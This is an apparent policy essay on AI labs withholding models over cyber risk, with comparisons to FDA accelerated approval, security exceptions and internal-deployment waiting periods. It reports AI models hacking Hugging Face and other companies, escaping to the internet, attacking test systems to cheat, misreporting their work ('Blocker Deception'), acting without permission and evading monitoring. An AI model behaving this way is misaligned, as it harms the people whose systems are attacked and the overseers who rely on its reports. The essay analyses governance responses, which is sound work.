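OpenAI acted before it was sure of the rating. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company reached its conclusion the night before the announcement, after a few days of test results and expert advice. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, though it could have kept testing quietly until the results were clearer.

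Accounts differ on how much the framework required. Fortune describes a commitment to pause development at the Critical level while OpenAI worked out further safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a duty to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI's response was closer to the slowdown Axios describes. Some training and testing of Astra continued under the new rules while many other jobs waited for more secure systems, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The large runs it held back longest were for future versions of Astra, so they did not delay the September release. The company says it delayed that release to strengthen and test the model's protections.

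### Safeguards written during the case

The threshold was in place before Astra, but OpenAI worked out many of the safeguards during the summer. In the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, it defined new requirements for isolating programs that a model writes and for keeping risky work away from the internet. It also extended its monitoring, which had concentrated on internal deployment and the most advanced training runs and had missed some other work in which models used tools. The new system covered all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. If it flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

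OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A company that wanted only to appear careful would probably have chosen a method that used less. These changes raised the ordinary standard.

However, OpenAI wrote the new requirements, applied them and decided that Astra had passed, all in under four weeks from the first warning. It had already restarted the large training run by the time it made the Critical rating official, so nearly all of the delay came while the rating was still provisional. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced both the rating and the company's judgement that the safeguards were sufficient.

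The test results gave OpenAI some grounds for confidence. In one test, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. In another, the models faced very hard tasks and had a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none. But a refusal rate of 91.5% is not enough by itself. If someone tried 20 unrelated tricks, each with an 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work is about 83%. This is why OpenAI adds other safeguards, such as filters and closer monitoring of risky accounts.

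Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the system card to explain how the cheating test related to Astra's training and which evaluations it had built afterwards. It also added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. Readers would have benefited from those qualifications on launch day. OpenAI had been more open about another weakness. Its *Safety overview* (2026) listed among its main points that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol.

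Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 on the same day that OpenAI confirmed Astra's rating, and GPT-6 Astra came out two days later. Competition may have influenced the timing, but the dates are weak evidence of that because OpenAI must have been preparing the launch for more than two days. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying users and developers were to follow within days. OpenAI kept the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

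Despite the August safeguards, a research model exploited a configuration error in September to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This pause lasted about a month, compared with two weeks in the summer. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that it also affected the company's own use of its most advanced models.

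OpenAI cut its frontier training off from the internet before resuming it on 23 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company then had its strongest models attack the new barriers, and that the models found ways through some of them. In November the company published safeguards for research, internal deployment and public release. One stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes someone to notice a problem.

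### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

On 28 September, during the second training pause, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had or had not done, and more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

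OpenAI delayed its latest model days or weeks before launch, after researchers raised security concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said this version "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). This is the clearest case in the public record of an AI developer's own review stopping a commercial release.

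OpenAI quickly moved on to other models. On 26 October it published a safety report on GPT-6.1 Terra, another model with the same version number, in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November, seven weeks after the cancellation. According to the summary of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. The card has a section on this problem, headed "Blocker Deception".

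That sounds like a milder version of one of the faults that led OpenAI to drop GPT-6.1. It may be much milder, and OpenAI may reasonably have decided to release an otherwise sound model with it. Outsiders would need both models' scores on the same tests to check. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring in some tests, and it showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because such tests are likely to become more misleading over time.

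Between the start of September and mid-November, OpenAI published safety results for at least six models and scrapped one. A company with strong review may still block few releases, because testing throughout development should catch most problems before a model is nearly ready to launch. OpenAI also shut down an unreleased model that played a key part in the Hugging Face attack, according to Fortune (2026).

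### What made the holds possible

For each withheld model, the company could cite a test result. Mythos Preview and Astra were too good at hacking, and GPT-6.1 Astra was measurably worse than the model before it. But a bad result did not always stop a release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra although it was harder to monitor than Sol, and GPT-6.2 Astra although it was even harder to monitor in some tests. The Preparedness Framework set a threshold for hacking in advance, but OpenAI does not appear to have had a similar one for how well it can monitor a model. The hacking threshold can't explain the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, though, because its criteria don't include dishonesty or overstepping permission.

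A recent public incident, the Hugging Face break-in, seems to have influenced OpenAI. The company told reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But in its own post, OpenAI described restricting what models could do in its research clusters immediately after the break-in, and gave the incident as one of two reasons for urgency. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview three months before that summer's break-ins came to light, so a company could decide to restrict a model without a public incident.

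The theory of normalisation of deviance predicts that people will become stricter after a visible accident, so OpenAI's behaviour in August and September does not count strongly against it. OpenAI's behaviour after a year without a visible accident will be a better test. If the company still uses a fifth as much computing power for monitoring as for the work it monitors, the new standard will have lasted. If it has cut that share, outsiders would need to know whether monitoring had become more efficient or only less thorough.

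Cancelling a model costs a company much less when a replacement is nearly ready. Suppose a new model would bring in $5 million a day more than the current one. Waiting 50 days for its successor would cost $250 million, while waiting a year would cost more than $1.8 billion. OpenAI told Zeff that it would focus on making future models safer and expected them to be even more capable than GPT-6.1 Astra. It therefore gave up a few weeks of sales without accepting a lasting limit on what it would build. Companies may find it much harder to hold back a model when the same fault affects everything else they are developing.

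Outside scrutiny was intense throughout. In August, American lawmakers were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). OpenAI announced the end of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives met President Trump at the White House. The model's faults were sufficient reason to cancel the launch. OpenAI also stood to benefit from looking careful, though cancelling a launch is an expensive way to do so.

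Several academics quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision but did not want to rely on the company's goodwill. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said outsiders need a way to find out how such decisions are made, and called for independent oversight.

Not all of OpenAI's rivals stopped when it did. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded to the August pause by saying its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. Anthropic made this bold claim less than three weeks after disclosing that its models had broken into three companies. It later paused the general release of new advanced models too. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since argued that a company which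 holds back alone can fall behind competitors, and has proposed shared limits. That risk makes the 2026 holds more impressive, but also gives companies a reason not to repeat them.

### Models in use before any review

Holding back a release does not protect outsiders from internal deployment, which starts long before a launch. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports on a 29 September briefing by GovAI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning. Chan said that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that internal safeguards had not been deployed. He thought this might have contributed to some of the recent incidents but did not name any.

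The companies' own accounts support him. OpenAI said it had intentionally left safeguards off during the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic said its models had been running without the monitoring and filters it uses on public versions when they hacked three companies. There can be good reasons to test this way. Testers have to switch off a model's refusals to learn the most it could do for an attacker, and a model still in training may not have learned to refuse yet. But that leaves only the barriers around the test to contain the model, and in these cases they failed.

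OpenAI concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. If so, the company had protected outsiders better from the models it sold than from those it was still testing. Chan similarly said that published evaluations may not represent the conditions in which the companies use their models.

OpenAI has begun to run safety checks earlier. New Astra models must now pass alignment tests before employees can use them, then go through a period of restricted use before becoming widely available inside the company as coding agents. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, proposing that developers be required to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called its guidelines early and said it was still working on a framework to put them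 into practice.

These checks remain largely OpenAI's own. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to satisfy Californian and European law, applies to models it has released. OpenAI extends it to internal deployment only "in some cases", to address the risk that a model might get around human oversight. If an employee gives a new model access to the company's systems a month before launch, that may be riskier than the launch itself, and the framework may not cover it.

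## What happened when exceptions were tightened

Congress tightened the rules on accelerated approval in December 2022, after the dispute over aducanumab and years of complaints about late trials. The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA) lets the FDA require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval, or to start it by a set date afterwards. Companies must report on the trial every 180 days instead of once a year. The act also gave the FDA a faster way to withdraw a drug if the trial fails or the company neglects it. If erosion can be reversed, there should be evidence of it among drugs approved since then.

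Under the law, the FDA "may" require an early trial, so a lot depends on how the agency uses this power. In draft guidance, the FDA counts a trial as under way if it has a realistic completion date, is making progress towards it and has begun enrolling patients. As of May 2026, the agency had not published final guidance (Anbil, 2026, *Here's How FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway Has Evolved Since '24*).

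### Trials that start earlier

The trial status figures below come from *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* and Citeline's *FDORA Effect?*, and the rest come from Kaltenboeck and colleagues.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory trial had started by approval | 100 of 133 cancer uses, 1992–2022 | 10 of 11 new drugs, 2023 |
| Withdrawals of cancer uses | 6 in 1999–2021 | 25 from then until early 2026 |
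| Time from the FDA's proposal to withdrawal when the company appealed | 11 months and 30 months | 7 months |
| Average time to regular approval, cancer uses | 4.3 years, 1992–2013 | 2.3 years, 2014–2024 |

The share of drugs with a trial under way rose from 75% to 91%, but the second figure is based on only 11 drugs. If the true rate had stayed at 75%, there would still be about a one in five chance that at least ten of the 11 had a trial under way. The older group also includes only cancer uses that the FDA had already converted or withdrawn, not those still waiting for results. Many of those still waiting probably started their trials late, so the real improvement may be larger than these figures suggest.

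Companies must have planned many of the 2023 trials before the law passed. Tofersen, a drug for an inherited form of the nerve disease ALS, is an example. Premier Research's *Accelerated Approval and Confirmatory Trials* presents it as a model of compliance with the new requirements, but the drug's confirmatory trial began in June 2021. PharmaVoice reports that the FDA had already said in 2014 guidance that such trials would usually be under way.

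The FDA has enforced the requirement, though. According to Premier Research, the agency turned down an application due for a decision in 2024 because the main part of the confirmatory trial had not begun enrolling. Other drugs with accelerated approval were available for the same disease, which made the refusal less harmful to patients.

Starting confirmatory trials early should shorten the wait for regular approval, but perhaps not by much overall. Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* gives an average wait of three years when the trial is already running at accelerated approval and 4.9 years when it starts later. If the early start explains that whole gap, raising the share of early starters from 75% to 91% would cut the average from about 3.5 years to 3.2.

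USC Schaeffer Center's *Enhance the Accelerated Approval Pathway* warns that the requirement can also delay treatment, because companies must do work before approval that they used to do after it. If a company needs six months to start enrolling patients, every patient waits six months longer for the drug, but by Citeline's averages doctors find out whether it works about a year and five months sooner. The earlier answer is worth the delay if the drug turns out to be useless, but not for a patient who dies in those six months and whom the drug would have saved.

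In September 2025 the FDA granted accelerated approval to Forzinity, a drug for a genetic disease that affects fewer than 150 Americans, but did not require the company to begin enrolling patients in its trial until early 2026. The company had planned to fund the trial by selling a voucher it would receive on approval, so it might never have been able to start the trial before approval. The FDA has therefore already made an exception to the stricter rule, and this exception seems reasonable.

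### Withdrawals rose before the law passed

The rise in withdrawals came mostly before the reform. By May 2022, 13% of the 278 accelerated approvals had ended in withdrawal, half of them (about 18) since January 2021, according to HHS OIG's *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*. In April 2021 the FDA publicly reviewed six uses of a popular class of cancer drugs for which trials had not confirmed a benefit. Four companies gave up uses of their drugs before the agency's advisers met, according to IntuitionLabs' *Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Trial Status 2026* (2026).

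IntuitionLabs also cites a study in *The Lancet Oncology* that counted 23 withdrawn cancer uses by April 2023, four months after the law passed. Seventeen of these had come in the previous three years. Kaltenboeck and colleagues give a total of 31 for early 2026. If both teams counted the same way, only about eight uses were withdrawn in the nearly three years after April 2023, so the pace roughly halved after the reform. The FDA may already have dealt with most of the backlog of failed drugs, so the slowdown doesn't necessarily mean that it became lenient again. In June 2026 the cancer drug Tazverik lost two uses after its confirmatory trial found more new blood cancers among patients.

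The FDA seems to win disputes faster now, but there has been only one since the reform. The FDA took seven months to withdraw Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer myeloma, compared with 30 months for Makena, which was supposed to prevent premature births. It also had a stronger reason to hurry with Pepaxto, because that drug's trial had found more deaths among patients who took it, while Makena's had only failed to show a benefit.

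The fall in conversion times is weak evidence of the law's effect, because the comparison splits the record at 2014, eight years before the law. Kaltenboeck and colleagues also report that the average time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years to 3.2. Both comparisons probably leave out the slowest recent cases because those have not finished yet.

Other signs of improvement came before the law. AIS Health's *Studies Highlight Concerns About Accelerated Approval Pathway* describes research in which the evidence behind accelerated approvals weakened from 2015 to 2020, then steadied or recovered in 2021 and 2022. Citeline's *Accelerated Approval Decline?* (2022) observed that the FDA was granting noticeably fewer accelerated approvals before Congress acted. The agency was under heavy criticism in those years and seems to have tightened its practice. Congress also stepped in when the record looked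 especially bad, and some improvement often follows a bad period even without intervention.

During the pandemic, the FDA partly reversed the erosion of accelerated approval with powers it already had. The new law probably helped a little, by getting some trials started earlier and shortening appeals.

### What the reform left unchanged

An agency can also leave its new powers unused. The FDA gave the gene therapy Elevidys full approval in June 2024 despite its failed trial, overruling three review teams and two senior officials, according to Anbil. It did not require a new placebo-controlled trial, and it did not remove non-walking children from the drug's label until November 2025, after the deaths from liver failure.

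Some confirmatory trials for older approvals also remain unfinished. The FDA approved the lymphoma drug Folotyn in 2009 and was still negotiating over its confirmatory trial in 2023. The company now expects to finish the trial in 2030, 21 years after approval.

The inspector general's review of January 2025 examined 24 drugs with accelerated approval and raised concerns about three. The concerns were about how the FDA handled scientific disagreements, recorded its meetings and used analyses that the companies had not planned in advance. Two of the three drugs have since left the market, and the third has a delayed confirmatory trial. Three in 24 is one in eight, which the USC Schaeffer Center treats as a small share of approvals. But even if the 24 drugs were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 32%. Because the review examined how the FDA reached its decisions,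 it can't show whether companies have finished their trials sooner since 2022.

A better test would repeat, for drugs approved since the reform, a count that RAPS reports for earlier approvals. Of 177 follow-up trials for uses approved between 2012 and July 2021, 54% missed their due date. Companies usually plan about four years for a confirmatory trial, so most trials for drugs approved since the reform will not be due until 2027 or later.

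Researchers should count regular approvals alongside accelerated ones. Most cancer drugs judged on surrogate endpoints already get regular approval, and if stricter rules push more companies towards it, the record of accelerated approval will improve while patients get less evidence. Federal agencies may have done something similar when they reclassified AI uses instead of requesting waivers.

### Limits on security exceptions

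Security teams usually limit exceptions by setting expiry dates, capping the number open at once, or requiring a signature from someone outside the department requesting the exception. The audits of the US State Department and Australia's My Health Record counted overdue work but did not measure the effects of any of these limits.

An expiry date on an exception helps only if the company acts when it arrives. If the server stays connected, the exception is simply recorded as overdue. Disconnecting the server automatically would force a decision, but it might also interrupt payroll. A cap of 20 open exceptions encourages managers to close those they no longer need, but it also encourages them to group several servers under one exception.

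Independent sign-off is probably the most promising of these limits, because the person who signs loses nothing by refusing. At NASA, the same manager imposed the launch constraint on the shuttle's booster joints and then waived it six times. But an outsider who signs may know too little about the system to judge the request.

The closest measured result is from the hospital trial, where an e-mail warning prevented nearly all repeat look-ups without authorisation. But that trial tested a response to people who broke a rule, whereas most security exceptions have a manager's approval. A company could test independent sign-off itself. If 200 exceptions were due for renewal, it could send a random half to the usual manager and the rest to someone in another department, then count how many servers in each group were still unpatched a year later. Counting servers instead of exception forms would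 stop managers from improving the result by combining several requests into one.

### A waiting period before internal use

The most detailed proposal for a stricter AI rule is *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. It would set a minimum testing period before a developer's own staff could use a new model.

The developer would send an outside auditor a hash of each checkpoint, a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact weights. For at least ten days, staff could use that checkpoint only for safety testing and for training the next one. If training had to stop during the wait, developers would have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Lawmakers might later raise the wait to as much as 90 days, because some problems take longer to find, such as those that appear only when many copies of a model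 work together.

In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early for one incident. Suppose the wait is 30 days and a developer files a checkpoint on 1 March, so staff can normally start using it on 31 March. On 12 March an older model is already doing damage, and the new checkpoint could help stop it. The auditor releases it for that purpose only, and the public body that sets the standards must then confirm or revoke the decision by a deadline. If the developer trains the model further and files the new version on 20 March, that version has a different hash, so the earlier permission doesn't cover it and staff have to wait until 19 April to use it.

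This exception is much narrower than the FDA's March 2020 policy on antibody tests, which let any company start selling its test once it had notified the agency. The developer cannot grant itself the exception, and it does not carry over to the next model. But revoking it will not undo harm already done, and an auditor who depends on the developer for future work may find it hard to refuse a request.

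The proposal also guards against the gradual drift that occurred at NASA. A family of models comes under the rule once any version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. If each version is 5% better than the one before, no single step looks big, but the fifth version is about 28% better than the last model that waited. People can disagree about what counts as "substantially" more capable, and the developer makes the first judgement, so the post includes a penalty for developers that wrongly leave a model out.

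A fixed waiting period doesn't guarantee that the developer will spend it testing, since they could leave a checkpoint alone for 29 days and test it only on the last day. The wait could instead end when the developer has completed certain tests, but that would bring back the pressure to finish them quickly.

The main drawback is slower progress. Amodei has outlined principles for AI legislation that include limits on how fast AI systems improve their successors. One way to limit this is to have companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research. Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) put these waits into a forecasting model of AI progress in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. In their model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delay is small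 because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

Those figures are forecasts from one model of how AI will develop. If they are roughly right, a few months is little to give up for two months of testing on every major model. But Amodei hopes that slowing down will provide an extra year or two, and Gould and Bostock think the proposed waits would not provide that much. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly favour a cap on the share of computing power that a company uses to make its models more capable, because it would slow the company down at once. Ideally, they would combine the cap with a wait. Anthropic made its commitment only in November 2026, so it is too soon to see whether its staff keep to the wait when a rival is ahead.

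*Beware delaying public deployment* (2026) argues that a rule delaying only public release could make things worse. Developers would keep using their best models to build stronger ones, while outsiders would see only older models and have less time to react. When the post appeared, Anthropic had been using Claude Mythos internally for four months without releasing it to the public. The post accepts that a delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, but recommends one only if the developer also slows its internal use and development of models. Requiring a delay before internal use mostly addresses this objection.

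### Checking whether a company kept its own rules

Another weakness is that outsiders can rarely tell whether companies follow their own frameworks. Outside compliance reviews would address this. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) explains how an independent reviewer could check. The reviewer might pick a release, list what the framework required on that date, then read the test results, look at who approved the release and interview the staff involved. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to such reviews by 2025.

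Homewood and colleagues expect these reviews to improve compliance. They cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, though the research was not about AI companies. Reviews could also make competitor clauses harder to abuse. A company that wants to relax its safeguards because a rival's are weak would have a poor case if a reviewer had just confirmed that the rival was keeping its promises.

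Safety review has drawbacks. Reviewers may see secrets about a company's models and security, and one study found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Staff have to give up time for interviews and may hold back what they know. Some expenses are the same for small and large companies. A careless review may be worse than none if people trust it. Companies can reduce the security risk by vetting reviewers, logging which files they open and keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room.

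A review's effect depends largely on what happens when a company fails it. In the least demanding version that Homewood and colleagues describe, a company commissions a review when it chooses, announces only that the review took place, and delays nothing. This would do little to stop erosion. In their more ambitious versions, reviews happen every 12 months, and the company holds back certain actions until it complies in key areas.

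OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about who should have the power to stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposed regime cannot block a release. Under Anthropic's proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests.

A compliance review also cannot reveal when a company has weakened its framework and then followed the new version faithfully. The reviewer needs a record of the earlier rules to notice the change.

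### A register of exceptions

Suppose an AI company makes ten releases a quarter and keeps a register of every exception to its full review. Each release granted an exception gets ten days of testing. The last column assumes that every full review takes the median time.

| Quarter | Exceptions | Median full review | Average testing per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 of 10 | 60 days | 55 days |
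| Second | 3 of 10 | 58 days | 44 days |
| Third | 6 of 10 | 55 days | 28 days |
| Fourth | 2 of 10 | 12 days | 12 days |

Exceptions rose to six and then fell to two, but the average release got less than half as much testing in the fourth quarter as in the third, because the company had made its full review little longer than the review done under an exception. A board that sees only the number of exceptions will think the company has recovered.

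The company recorded two of its ten fourth-quarter releases as exceptions. The other eight had full reviews with a median length of 12 days, so at least four took 12 days or less. If the first quarter's rule would have treated a 12-day review as an exception, at least six of the ten releases were exceptions under that rule, and possibly all ten.

The number of days alone doesn't prove that the standard fell, because automated testing might do 60 days' work in 12. The register therefore also has to list the tests. If the company published a new version of the framework at the end of the third quarter that cut the required tests from 20 to six, the 14 missing tests would show that it had lowered its standard. If staff still completed all 20 tests in 12 days, the shorter review would be an improvement.

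The register should also record how each exception ended. The company granted ten exceptions in the first three quarters, and each left some tests to finish after release. Suppose staff completed the tests for two of them, and the new framework cancelled the tests for the other eight. Marking all ten as "closed" would make it look as if the company had finished all the tests on time, so the register should distinguish finished tests from cancelled ones.

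Each entry would therefore need the model's hash, the version of the framework in force, the tests required and completed, the reason for the exception, the names of those who requested and approved it, and its expiry date. Ordinary releases need entries too, since otherwise nobody can calculate the median. An internal audit team could keep the register if it reports to the board and not to the managers who launch the models. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, note that such internal assurance has had much less attention than outside evaluations and safety frameworks.

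An outside reviewer could then compare the register with the company's public launches and its logs of the models staff used. Any model that appears in the launches or logs but not in the register has either skipped the review or been reclassified as too minor to need one.
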